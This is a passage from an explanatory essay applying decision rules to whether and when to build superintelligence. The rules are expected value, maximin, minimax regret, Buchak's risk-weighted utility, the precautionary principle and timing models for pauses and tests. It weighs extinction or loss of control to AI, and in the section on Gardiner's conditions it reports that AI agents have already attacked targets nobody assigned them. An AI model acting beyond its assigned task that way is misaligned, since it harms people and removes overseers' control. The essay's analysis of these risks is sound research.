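Suppose each person values humanity's survival as highly as 40 more years of their own life, so that they would be barely willing to die for it. If holding guarantees that survival, holding is worth 80 years and success 1,440, and the break-even risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent. It would fall to 10 percent only if people valued humanity's survival as highly as about 12,200 years of their own lives. With a 3 percent discount rate, however, valuing humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives lowers the break-even risk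 from 44 to 28 percent. Leaving out future people is therefore a serious omission, but in the undiscounted model the 1,400 years of life from success would still justify a high risk unless people cared about posterity far more than about themselves.

Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A critic pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. But for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse, because under the plan about 240 million people would survive and could have descendants.

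Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out many things that matter, including how the gains are distributed. He added that actively killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology progress isn't, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave people with wildly unequal lives, which counts against it on some moral views.

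Bostrom is right about what the model shows, and the paper says the analysis doesn't support particular policies. But readers had some excuse for thinking otherwise. The paper's tables of these cut-offs have "Acceptable AI-risk" in their titles, and its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as often worth accepting. The critic also pointed out that the objection still holds if 97 is changed to a lower number. In some of Bostrom's more complicated models, the best time to launch still carries a risk of tens of percent, and killing a third of the population to benefit the rest would be monstrous too.

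The distinction between killing and allowing a risk helps Bostrom less than it may seem to, because a company that launches a superintelligence knowing that it might kill everyone is doing more than allowing a risk. The comparison is still unfair in one respect, because in the gamble everyone has the same chance and nobody knowingly sacrifices a particular group. How much that matters depends on whether people agreed to the gamble, which life expectancy doesn't measure.

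### Checking a claim about tolerable risk

Suppose someone claims that a 20 percent risk of extinction is worth taking. If extinction is the only catastrophe and has a value of zero, then by the formula they must also think that holding is worth less than 80 percent as much as success. That claim is easier to discuss than whether 20 percent sounds high.

The value of holding needs the closest look, because most of the large break-even risks come from comparing building now with *never* building. If people could wait ten years and then build at a risk of 10 percent, holding would be worth about 990 years of life on Bostrom's numbers instead of 40. The break-even risk for building now would fall from 97 to 29 percent. The 20 percent claim would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

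The acceptable risk depends just as much on whose welfare the person is counting. On a person-affecting view with long lives at stake, a 20 percent risk can seem acceptable. On an impersonal view, it is worth taking only if waiting would leave humanity with more than a 20 percent chance of never reaching a comparable future. People sometimes switch between the two views, citing the billions of future lives that AI could make possible and then the 170,000 people who die each day. The future lives are a reason to get the decision right, but they give little reason to hurry, unlike the daily deaths.

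If the benefits are mainly economic, the claim depends on whether utility has an upper limit and how close people already are to it. At θ = 1.5, with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, the break-even risk is 0.28 percent, 16 percent or just over 20 percent, depending on the level of consumption at which life becomes worth living. The calculation therefore requires both θ and that level.

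Finally, the claim may ignore endings worse than extinction. In the worked tree, 1 in 35 catastrophes is worse than extinction. Suppose such an ending means 1,400 years of misery for everyone, with each year as bad as a year after success would be good. If the alternative were never building, a 20 percent total risk of catastrophe would still be worth taking unless suffering counted for more than 135 times as much as happiness. If the alternative were waiting ten years and building at half the risk, that threshold would fall to about 27 times.

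## Using rules that give the worst endings more weight

A person can accept every probability and value in the worked tree and still refuse to choose by expected value. The usual reasons are that humanity will make this choice only once, that nobody can undo extinction, and that nobody knows the probabilities well.

The first reason is that an average is a weaker guide to a choice made once than to one made many times. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. Someone who can repeat the choice many times should take the coin, since 100 flips have less than a 2 percent chance of paying under $400, the total from taking $4 each time. For a single flip, reasonable people may choose differently. Build is a single choice with enormous stakes, and none of its possible outcomes is worth its average of 1.45.

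Irreversibility is a weaker reason to give the worst endings more weight. The tree's value for extinction already includes its permanence, because it counts the loss of the whole future. Irreversibility may be a reason to wait before building, but it doesn't show that expected value combines the numbers wrongly.

The third reason is that expected value needs precise probabilities. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and *ignorance* when they can't list the outcomes. Decisions about advanced AI are made under uncertainty at best.

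*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that could justify extra attention to bad endings. *Ambiguity aversion* means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are imprecise. *Risk avoidance* means giving worse scenarios more weight even when the probabilities are precise. Better forecasts could remove the reason for ambiguity aversion but not for risk avoidance.

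### Three rules that ignore probabilities

As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, decision theorists agree that we should reject an option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. This rule rejects neither Build nor Hold, because Build is better if it would lead to flourishing and Hold is better if Build would lead to catastrophe.

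*Maximin* ranks options by their worst ending. Build's worst ending is −100 and Hold's is 1, so maximin favours Hold. To apply the rule, the analyst only has to rank the endings from best to worst.

The main objection to maximin is that it is absurdly cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option gives 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and the other gives 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. If the first scenario has a 99 percent chance, this means accepting an average of 6.99 instead of 14.9 to avoid a 1 percent chance of being one point worse off.

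Evidence also has almost no effect on a maximin decision. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people live under the present policy, and knows from a vote how many would do better under a new one. The new policy could still be worse on average, so maximin keeps the present one whatever the vote. Similarly, research that cut the chance of the −100 ending from 1 percent to one in a trillion would not change a maximin decision. Defenders reply that the rule is only for special conditions, which the precautionary principle tries to specify.

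Under *minimax regret*, an option's regret in a given situation is how far it falls short of the best option in that situation. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across all situations is smallest.

| What Build would lead to | Value of Build | Value of Hold | Regret of Build | Regret of Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| An ordinary future | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
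| Extinction or loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worse than extinction | −100 | 1 | 101 | 0 |

The largest regret is 101 for Build and 9 for Hold, so minimax regret also favours Hold. Unlike maximin, though, minimax regret counts missed benefits, and the two rules often disagree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate would harm the animals that drink from the lake (−5), but losing the lake would be worse (−12). The iron may save the lake, the lake may recover anyway, or it may die whatever anyone does. The worst case is −17 with the iron and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with the iron, for adding it needlessly, and 7 without it, for losing a lake that the iron would have saved, so minimax regret favours adding it.

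According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule for precaution because it gives some weight to missed benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst case. People who worry about the cures and wealth that a ban on AI would prevent disagree in the same way with people who think only about the catastrophe.

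Oddly, adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision under minimax regret. Suppose we add a reckless option called Race, which is worth 120 in the situation where Build would lead to flourishing and −200 in every other. The largest regrets are now 110 for Build, 119 for Hold and 201 for Race. Build becomes the best choice, although the payoffs of Build and Hold have not changed.

A defender of the rule can reply that missing a chance of 120 is a bigger mistake than missing a chance of 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes maximum regret as the furthest an option can be from the best available one, so it depends on which options are available. This explains the result, but the result is still unattractive, because learning that it could also build AI recklessly shouldn't give a government a reason to build it carefully. Buchak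 adds that the rule ignores every regret except the largest.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The person picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best ending and gives the rest to the worst. Build beats Hold when

10α − 100(1 − α) > 1

which means that α must be above 101/110, or about 0.918. Only a person who gives nearly all the weight to the best ending would build.

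*Hurwicz's rule* uses only the best and worst endings, and it gives Build the same score whether the chance of flourishing is 20 percent or one in a billion. In its favour, it makes people state how optimistic they are, whereas maximin sets α at zero. All three rules make some sense for someone who has no idea how likely anything is. But forecasts about AI, though poor, contain some information, and ignoring it completely would be strange.

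### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that uses probabilities but lets a cautious person give worse outcomes more weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50. Yet it seems rational for her to choose the first. Her reason can't be that each extra species matters less to her than the last, in the way that extra money matters less to the rich.

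Under *risk-weighted expected utility*, we start with the value of an option's worst outcome and add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², uncertain gains count for less, so the rule is risk averse.

Build guarantees at least −100. It has a 99 percent chance of improving on that by 100, to extinction or better. It has a 65 percent chance of improving by 1 more, and a 20 percent chance of improving by another 9. With r(p) = p², Build is therefore worth

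−100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.65² × 1 + 0.20² × 9 = −1.21

Hold gives 1 for certain, so it is still worth 1 and wins easily. We can also express the calculation as a weight for each ending:

| Ending of Build | Value | Probability | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.40 |
| An ordinary future | 1 | 45% | 38.25% | 0.38 |
| Extinction or loss of control | 0 | 34% | 55.76% | 0 |
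| Worse than extinction | −100 | 1% | 1.99% | −1.99 |

This rule weights the worst ending at about twice its probability and flourishing at only a fifth of its. For Build to beat Hold, flourishing would have to be worth more than 65 ordinary futures, compared with 7.75 under expected value. Unlike maximin, the rule allows a good enough ending to justify the risk.

Squaring the probabilities gives the worse half of outcomes three times the weight of the better half, which is less extreme than it may look. Buchak suggests, speculatively, that five times is close to the most a reasonable person could choose. Much milder risk aversion is enough to reverse this choice. If r(p) is p raised to a power, Build falls below Hold once the power exceeds about 1.12. In Sheila's terms, people that cautious would trade an even chance of 100 birds for a guaranteed 46.

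The strongest objection is that an outcome shared by both options can change which one a person prefers. We can show this by adding numbers to an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. A person with r(p) = p² prefers a guaranteed benefit of 1 to a gamble with a 1 percent chance of 10, a 98 percent chance of 1 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Both options give 1 in the same 98 percent of cases. If we replace that 1 with nothing in both, the first option becomes a 2 percent chance of 1 and the second a 1 percent chance of 10, and the same person now prefers the second. Critics think the outcome in those 98 percent of cases shouldn't matter, because the choice doesn't affect it.

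Buchak's defenders answer that it does matter, because it determines whether a person can be certain of getting something. Taking the gamble means giving up a sure thing in the first choice but not in the second. Many people choose this way, and some don't change their minds after hearing the objection. This is some evidence that they really value security, though it doesn't show that they should.

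### Using a range of probabilities

Buchak's rule still needs a single probability for each ending. *Maxmin expected utility* is for people who have only a range of probabilities. They calculate an option's expected value for every set of probabilities they consider credible and judge the option by the lowest result.

Suppose someone thinks the worst ending has a probability between 0.5 and 2 percent, with extinction making up the difference. The value of Build then ranges from 1.95 to 0.45, while Hold is always worth 1. A person who judges each option by its lowest value compares 0.45 with 1 and chooses Hold.

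The choice depends entirely on the pessimistic end of the range. If the highest credible probability were 1.4 percent instead of 2, Build would be worth at least 1.05 and would be chosen, but at 1.5 percent it would not be. Few people could say why their range ends at 1.4 percent rather than 1.5. Including every published estimate would be even worse, because it would mean deciding as though Yudkowsky's p(doom) of more than 95 percent were correct, however many other experts gave low figures.

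A defender can reply that a single probability is no less arbitrary than a range, and that a range at least shows where the uncertainty matters instead of hiding it behind a figure like exactly 1 percent. A less pessimistic version of the rule gives some weight to both ends of the range. With equal weights, Build is worth 1.2 and beats Hold, so a person can take ambiguity seriously without always assuming the worst.

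### How much depends on the worst ending

All five alternatives to expected value favour Hold in the worked tree, except Hurwicz's rule when the person using it is very optimistic. They do so for different reasons, which become clearer if we value the worst ending at 0, the same as extinction, and keep the probability of catastrophe at 35 percent.

| Rule | Build | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
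| Expected value | 2.45 | 1 | Build |
| Maximin (value of the worst ending) | 0 | 1 | Hold |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1 | 9 | Build |
| Hurwicz's rule | 10α | 1 | Build if α is above 0.1 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 0.78 | 1 | Hold |
| Maxmin expected utility (lowest value) | 2.45 | 1 | Build |

Minimax regret and maxmin expected utility ruled out Build only because of the −100. Without it, the largest possible regret comes from missing out on flourishing, and uncertainty about the worst branch no longer affects the value of Build.

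Risk-weighted utility still favours Hold because flourishing is unlikely. With these weights, flourishing would have to be worth more than about 15 ordinary futures to justify building. Someone who rejects Build for this reason could change their mind if flourishing became more likely, even if extinction remained quite likely. Another cautious person, who fears only the worst ending, would want evidence about that ending instead.

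### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules often summed up as "better safe than sorry". The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures just because they lack full scientific certainty. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. OpenAI has proposed a similar shift in the burden, in which developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each capability threshold.

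Strong versions of these rules easily demand too much. If preventing catastrophe always comes first, a society would have to give up almost everything it values to make a tiny risk slightly smaller. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves, for two plausible formulations of the precautionary principle, that it is hard to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

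#### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem by limiting when the principle applies. Drawing on John Rawls, he would use maximin only under four conditions:

- People can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
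- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. The premium costs something, but people don't much mind losing it, and they couldn't accept losing their home.

Advanced AI clearly meets the third condition, since almost everyone finds extinction unacceptable. It largely meets the first, because published estimates of p(doom) differ widely.

According to Hopster, writers on precaution all agree on the fourth condition, that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Extinction or loss of control probably qualifies, because many AI researchers give it at least a 10 percent chance and AI agents have already attacked targets that nobody gave them. The −100 ending is less certain to qualify, because there is much less evidence about how it might happen. But removing it from the tree wouldn't change Gardiner's answer, because maximin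 favours Hold even if extinction is the worst possible ending.

AI may not meet the second condition. People who expect superintelligence to extend their lives from 40 more years to 1,400 care a great deal about the gains, and a patient with a fatal disease may care about little else. The condition holds for someone who thinks extra wealth would make an already comfortable life only slightly better, or that no benefit could compensate for a risk of extinction. So Gardiner's principle supports Hold mainly for people who already had reasons to prefer it.

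The condition also requires the cautious option to *guarantee* an acceptable minimum. Hold does this in the worked tree, but no real policy can. If a nuclear war could kill everyone while humanity waits, or a rival could build the same AI, extinction is the worst case under both options and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Decision-makers would then have to compare how likely extinction is under each, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

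Some philosophers reject this approach. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases and argues that no single decision rule can capture what precaution is.

#### Precaution with limits

Buchak offers risk-weighted utility as a replacement for the precautionary principle. In her simplified climate example, limiting emissions has a 1 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and is otherwise worth 0. Leaving emissions unlimited has a 5 percent chance of the same disaster and is otherwise worth 500. The expected value is −100 with limits and −25 without them, so leaving emissions unlimited is better by that measure. Risk-weighted utility replaces the probability p of avoiding the disaster with r(p). If r(p) is p raised to the power of 2.5, which is close to the most cautious attitude she considers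 reasonable, the values become about −248 with limits and −764 without them, and limiting emissions is better.

Under Buchak's rule, a large enough benefit can still justify a higher risk of disaster. Even this cautious person would accept that risk if the benefit of unlimited emissions rose from 500 to more than about 1,090. Maximizing expected value would require a benefit of only about 420. Similarly, people who are cautious about AI can admit that a long ban would lead to lost lives, and that some losses would be too great to justify it. She argues that we should be very cautious when choosing for future people, because we can't know whether they would accept the risk.

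Another argument for precaution is that the tree is probably missing some endings. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines choices between a well-understood option and one that may bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks makes the less understood option look better than it is. Under one of the paper's rules, the safe option wins if the weight on unlisted possibilities, multiplied by the safe option's advantage there, exceeds the risky option's weighted lead on the listed ones. Build leads by 0.45 on the listed endings. If those keep their full weight and the unlisted ones get a weight of 0.05, Hold wins when its advantage on the unlisted endings is more than 9. But new technology has also brought many pleasant surprises, and banning it could bring unpleasant ones, so the argument holds only if there is reason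 to expect worse surprises from building than from holding.

#### The bar for taking a risk seriously

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the more modest principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Price thinks dismissing such a severe risk requires near certainty that it won't happen, and that the editors couldn't have had that certainty when leading AI scientists were worried.

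His point about the burden of proof is persuasive. Hospitals test many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If wrongly ignoring AI risk could kill everyone, and wrongly worrying about it wastes some researchers' time, people who want to ignore it need much better evidence than people who want to study it.

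Price also suggests a standard for how safe AI should be. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He regards this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of an AI that could end the human species. NASA managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

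Price considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that nobody had them for the shuttle either, and that expert judgement is often all there is when a decision can't wait. He also considers the objection that a low bar makes us vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. He accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny.

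The aviation standard is harder to defend than the low bar, because airlines can cancel a flight without endangering the passengers, but humanity still faces risks while it waits. Natural hazards alone may carry a 0.03 percent chance of extinction per century, about 3,000 times the aviation limit. A risk can be high enough to deserve serious study and still be worth taking if the alternative is worse.

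### When caution favours extinction

Risk aversion seems to support protecting humanity, but it can support the opposite if a future with people in it might be worse than no future. Suppose the future has a 0.6 percent chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 1. Its expected value is 0.39, so it is better than extinction. With r(p) = p², its value is

−100 + 0.994² × 101 = −0.21

which is below extinction's 0. A person with this attitude would rather have extinction than any such future with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of −100. Expected value also favours extinction eventually, but only above about 1 percent. This is awkward for cautious supporters of Hold. If holding carries even a 0.6 percent risk of the worst ending, their own rule ranks extinction above it.

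Pettigrew develops this into an argument about *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. Either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion.

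The value of each future is measured in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future gets if the donor raises probabilities to the power of 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
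| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is clearly the best choice. The donation adds about a billion years of extremely happy life on average, while saving a hundred young children adds about 7,000 ordinary years. But the risk-averse donor reverses the ranking. Although the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, it gets only about a fifth of the weight. The future as a whole then has a negative value, and the Quiet End Foundation does best. The donor need not be extremely risk-averse to reach this result. The same attitude values a 50% chance of 100 birds at about 35 birds for certain.

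Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't risk averse. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide whether to go on. A fall would injure them all, she has no time to ask the others, and she knows that three of them would prefer to go down. He thinks she should turn back, and that anyone making a choice that could harm a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Since most people are risk averse, everyone might then have to favour extinction.

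He doesn't urge anyone to do this. He is agnostic about what follows, expects many readers to take the conclusion to show that one of the premises is false, and hopes the paper won't change where people donate.

#### Changing the model

One reply is that a happy future would contain other goods besides pleasure, such as great art and science, and that a miserable future would contain nothing equally bad to match them. By Pettigrew's calculations, these goods would have to make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable to change the choice at a power of 1.5, and more than eight times as valuable at 1.6. Changing the probability of extinction makes no difference at any level.

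His result is less secure if the charities can also improve the quality of the future. The Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice at a power of 1.5, but at 1.7 it does so only once happy futures become nearly ten times as likely relative to miserable ones.

The result also depends heavily on how rare the good future is. Raising a probability to the power of 1.5 changes it little when it is high, but divides one in 100,000 by more than 300. Suppose the happy future had a 10 percent chance and the miserable one 0.1 percent, so that happiness was still 100 times as likely. Their weights would be about 3.2 and 0.15 percent, and the same donor would firmly support survival. Pettigrew's argument is therefore a problem mainly for people who think very good futures are very unlikely, because their case for survival rests on an outcome that gets almost no weight under risk aversion.

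#### Rejecting the conclusion

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object to the argument at several points. They doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless we officially represent them. Many people feel that the lead climber should turn back, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to serious risks they haven't agreed to would explain this feeling more naturally than giving extra weight to cautious people. They don't claim that such a duty exists.

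They also argue that the idea breaks down for people who don't exist yet, because our choices affect what those people will be like. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. That child would grow up cautious and reject such a gamble. Or she can wait and have a different child, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. That child would grow up loving risk and prefer the gamble. If she follows the attitude of whichever child she has, she should always have made the other choice. Policies that shape the distant future may well have the same problem.

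Their third objection is practical. Even someone whose main aim is to avoid a miserable future can work against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming instead of working for extinction. If both approaches reduce the risk of misery equally, the first is better because it makes a good or mediocre future more likely instead of extinction. Working for extinction could also make misery more likely, because hardly any society would end itself voluntarily and the attempt would probably involve violence and suffering.

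The practical objection is good advice, but it doesn't remove the theoretical problem. Someone using Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² would still have to choose certain extinction over a future with a 0.6 percent chance of −100 if those were the only two options. People who find that unacceptable have to reject the rule, make it less cautious, or decide that −100 is too low. Each of these changes would also make Build look better in the worked tree.

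### Bad outcomes and wasted effort

People who say they are risk averse may mean that they want to avoid a bad outcome for the world, or avoid spending their money on something that makes no difference. These attitudes lead small donors to opposite choices.

In the earlier example, a donor can reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million, which saves an average of 800 of the eight billion people now alive. Suppose the same money could instead save ten people from malaria, and that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving.

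If the donor applies r(p) = p² to what happens to the world, the safety work becomes more valuable. It raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.9000001, so the square of that chance rises by 0.00000018, which is worth 1,440 lives. If the donor instead applies the rule to their own contribution, the work has a one-in-ten-million chance of making a difference. Squaring that chance makes the work worth only 0.00008 lives, so the donor funds malaria work instead.

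Wanting visible results is understandable, and a milder form of this preference may support splitting a donation. Buchak argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each be a good reason to give to several charities instead of only the most promising one.

However, the world is no better or worse because a particular donor made the difference. A million donors like this one could together remove the whole 10 percent risk of extinction and save 800 million lives on average. If each of them insisted on making a difference personally, they would save ten million people from malaria and leave the risk of extinction at 10 percent.

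## Choosing when to act: waiting, testing and pacing

The worked tree offers a single choice between Build and Hold, but a developer who holds this year can still build next year. The developer is therefore choosing between *policies*, which specify what to do at each date given what people have learned by then. Building at once and never building are the two simplest policies, and there is often a better one between them.

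### How long to wait

Safety research may make a later launch less risky, but people face disease, war and other dangers while they wait. The *hazard* of such a danger is the chance per year that it strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet.

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, gives the simplest rule for deciding when to launch superintelligence. It assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers and a failed one kills everyone. A planner who only wants humanity to survive should wait as long as the annual percentage growth in the probability of a successful launch exceeds the annual risk of extinction from other dangers, and launch when the two rates are equal.

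Suppose another year of research would cut the risk of a launch from 5 to 4 percent. The chance of success would rise from 95 to 96 percent, a gain of about 1 percent, so waiting is worthwhile only if the background hazard is below about 1 percent a year. It is easy to overestimate the value of waiting by looking instead at the risk, which falls by a fifth.

If the risk of a launch falls at a steady rate *r* and the background hazard is *b*, the planner should launch once the risk is down to b/(b + r). With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and risk falling by about 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 1 percent.

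Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people alive today. In his basic timing model, everyone faces a 2.5 percent annual hazard of death before superintelligence (m₀) and a hazard of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch (m₁). Solving the model gives the risk at which to launch:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the formula gives 97 percent, the same as in the choice between building now and never building. If progress is faster, the risk at launch should be lower.

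| Risk falls each year by | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. When the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent, but 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime. When the risk falls by 90 percent a year, waiting is very valuable at first, but research removes nearly all the danger within two years. Waits are longest when progress falls between these rates, because it is then fast enough to be worth waiting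 for but still takes years to make a launch safe.

The hazard in the formula depends on whose survival counts. For an impersonal planner, ordinary deaths don't end humanity's future, so the relevant hazard is extinction from other causes, which the estimates given earlier put at 0.3 to 3 percent per *century*. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this planner would wait 40 to 62 years, while Bostrom's planner would wait eight months with the same forecast of safety progress.

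People who care mainly about themselves and a little about posterity may still want to wait much longer than the table suggests, because a longer wait can reduce their life expectancy fairly little. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching after 9.4 years gives an average of about 910 more years of life and a 19 percent risk of extinction. Launching after 20 years gives about 813 years and a 6 percent risk. Anyone who would give up about a tenth of their life expectancy to cut the risk of human extinction by two-thirds should prefer the later date.

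### Discounting and risk aversion

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the distant benefits of success but not the immediate losses from failure. Risk aversion about the length of life has a similar effect.

The next table shows how long Bostrom's planner waits when the risk starts at 50 percent. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
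|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% annual discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years lose value as a life gets longer | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The best wait barely depends on these assumptions when progress is fast, but it can be anything from zero to 29 years when progress is slow. Discounting can also shorten the wait if success would make life much better, because an impatient person wants those improvements soon. If life after success is twice as good and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from Bostrom's low value to his high one shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

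Even the cautious planner in the last row launches at a high risk unless progress is fast. The risk at launch is about 48 percent if progress is 1 percent a year, 21 percent if it is 10 percent, and 4 percent if it is 50 percent. Nobody has measured which of these rates is most realistic, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### Pausing after the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before anyone has built an artificial general intelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems. One of his scenarios makes these assumptions:

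| Period | Length | Risk falls each year by | Share of risk removed during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| After that | Unlimited | 2% | Depends on the wait |

A pause of 1.3 years removes about 48 percent of the remaining risk if it starts right after the system appears, and about 6 percent if it starts a few years earlier. In this scenario, if the risk starts at 50 percent, Bostrom's planner pauses for exactly 1.3 years and launches at a risk of about 20 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the planner pauses for about nine months.

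If the planner could also speed up development, the best policy for a starting risk of 50 percent would be to skip the first five years and still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26 percent instead of 20, but ordinary deaths would continue for five fewer years. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would see this as a bad trade.

By a rough calculation from these figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait would remove only about 4.5 percent of the risk, even at the fastest rate in the scenario. At the same rate, a 90-day pause, the top of Amodei's recommended range, would remove about 26 percent.

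The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If other medical advances cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year just as the system appeared, the 1.3-year pause would lengthen to 6.3 years. If nearly superintelligent AI instead doubled the death rate, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months.

Even a reliable forecast of better medicine is a reason to wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now. Research on ageing could therefore make people more willing to wait for safe AI.

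### What a test is worth

So far the planner has chosen a date in advance, without learning anything new about the system before then. A test lets the planner see some evidence before choosing. In decision analysis, the *value of information* is how much seeing the evidence first improves the decision, on average.

The upper limit is perfect foresight. In the worked tree, someone who knew how Build would turn out would build if it led to flourishing and hold if it led to either kind of catastrophe. If it led to an ordinary future, the choice wouldn't matter. They would get 10 with a probability of 20 percent and 1 otherwise, for an expected value of

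0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.8

Without foresight, Build is worth 1.45. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.35, more than a whole ordinary future.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test passes 90 percent of the systems that would lead to flourishing or an ordinary future, and 20 percent of those that would lead to either bad outcome.

| Result | Probability | Risk of catastrophe if built | Value of building | Best choice |
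|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 65.5% | 10.7% | 3.06 | Build |
| Fail | 34.5% | 81.2% | −1.61 | Hold |

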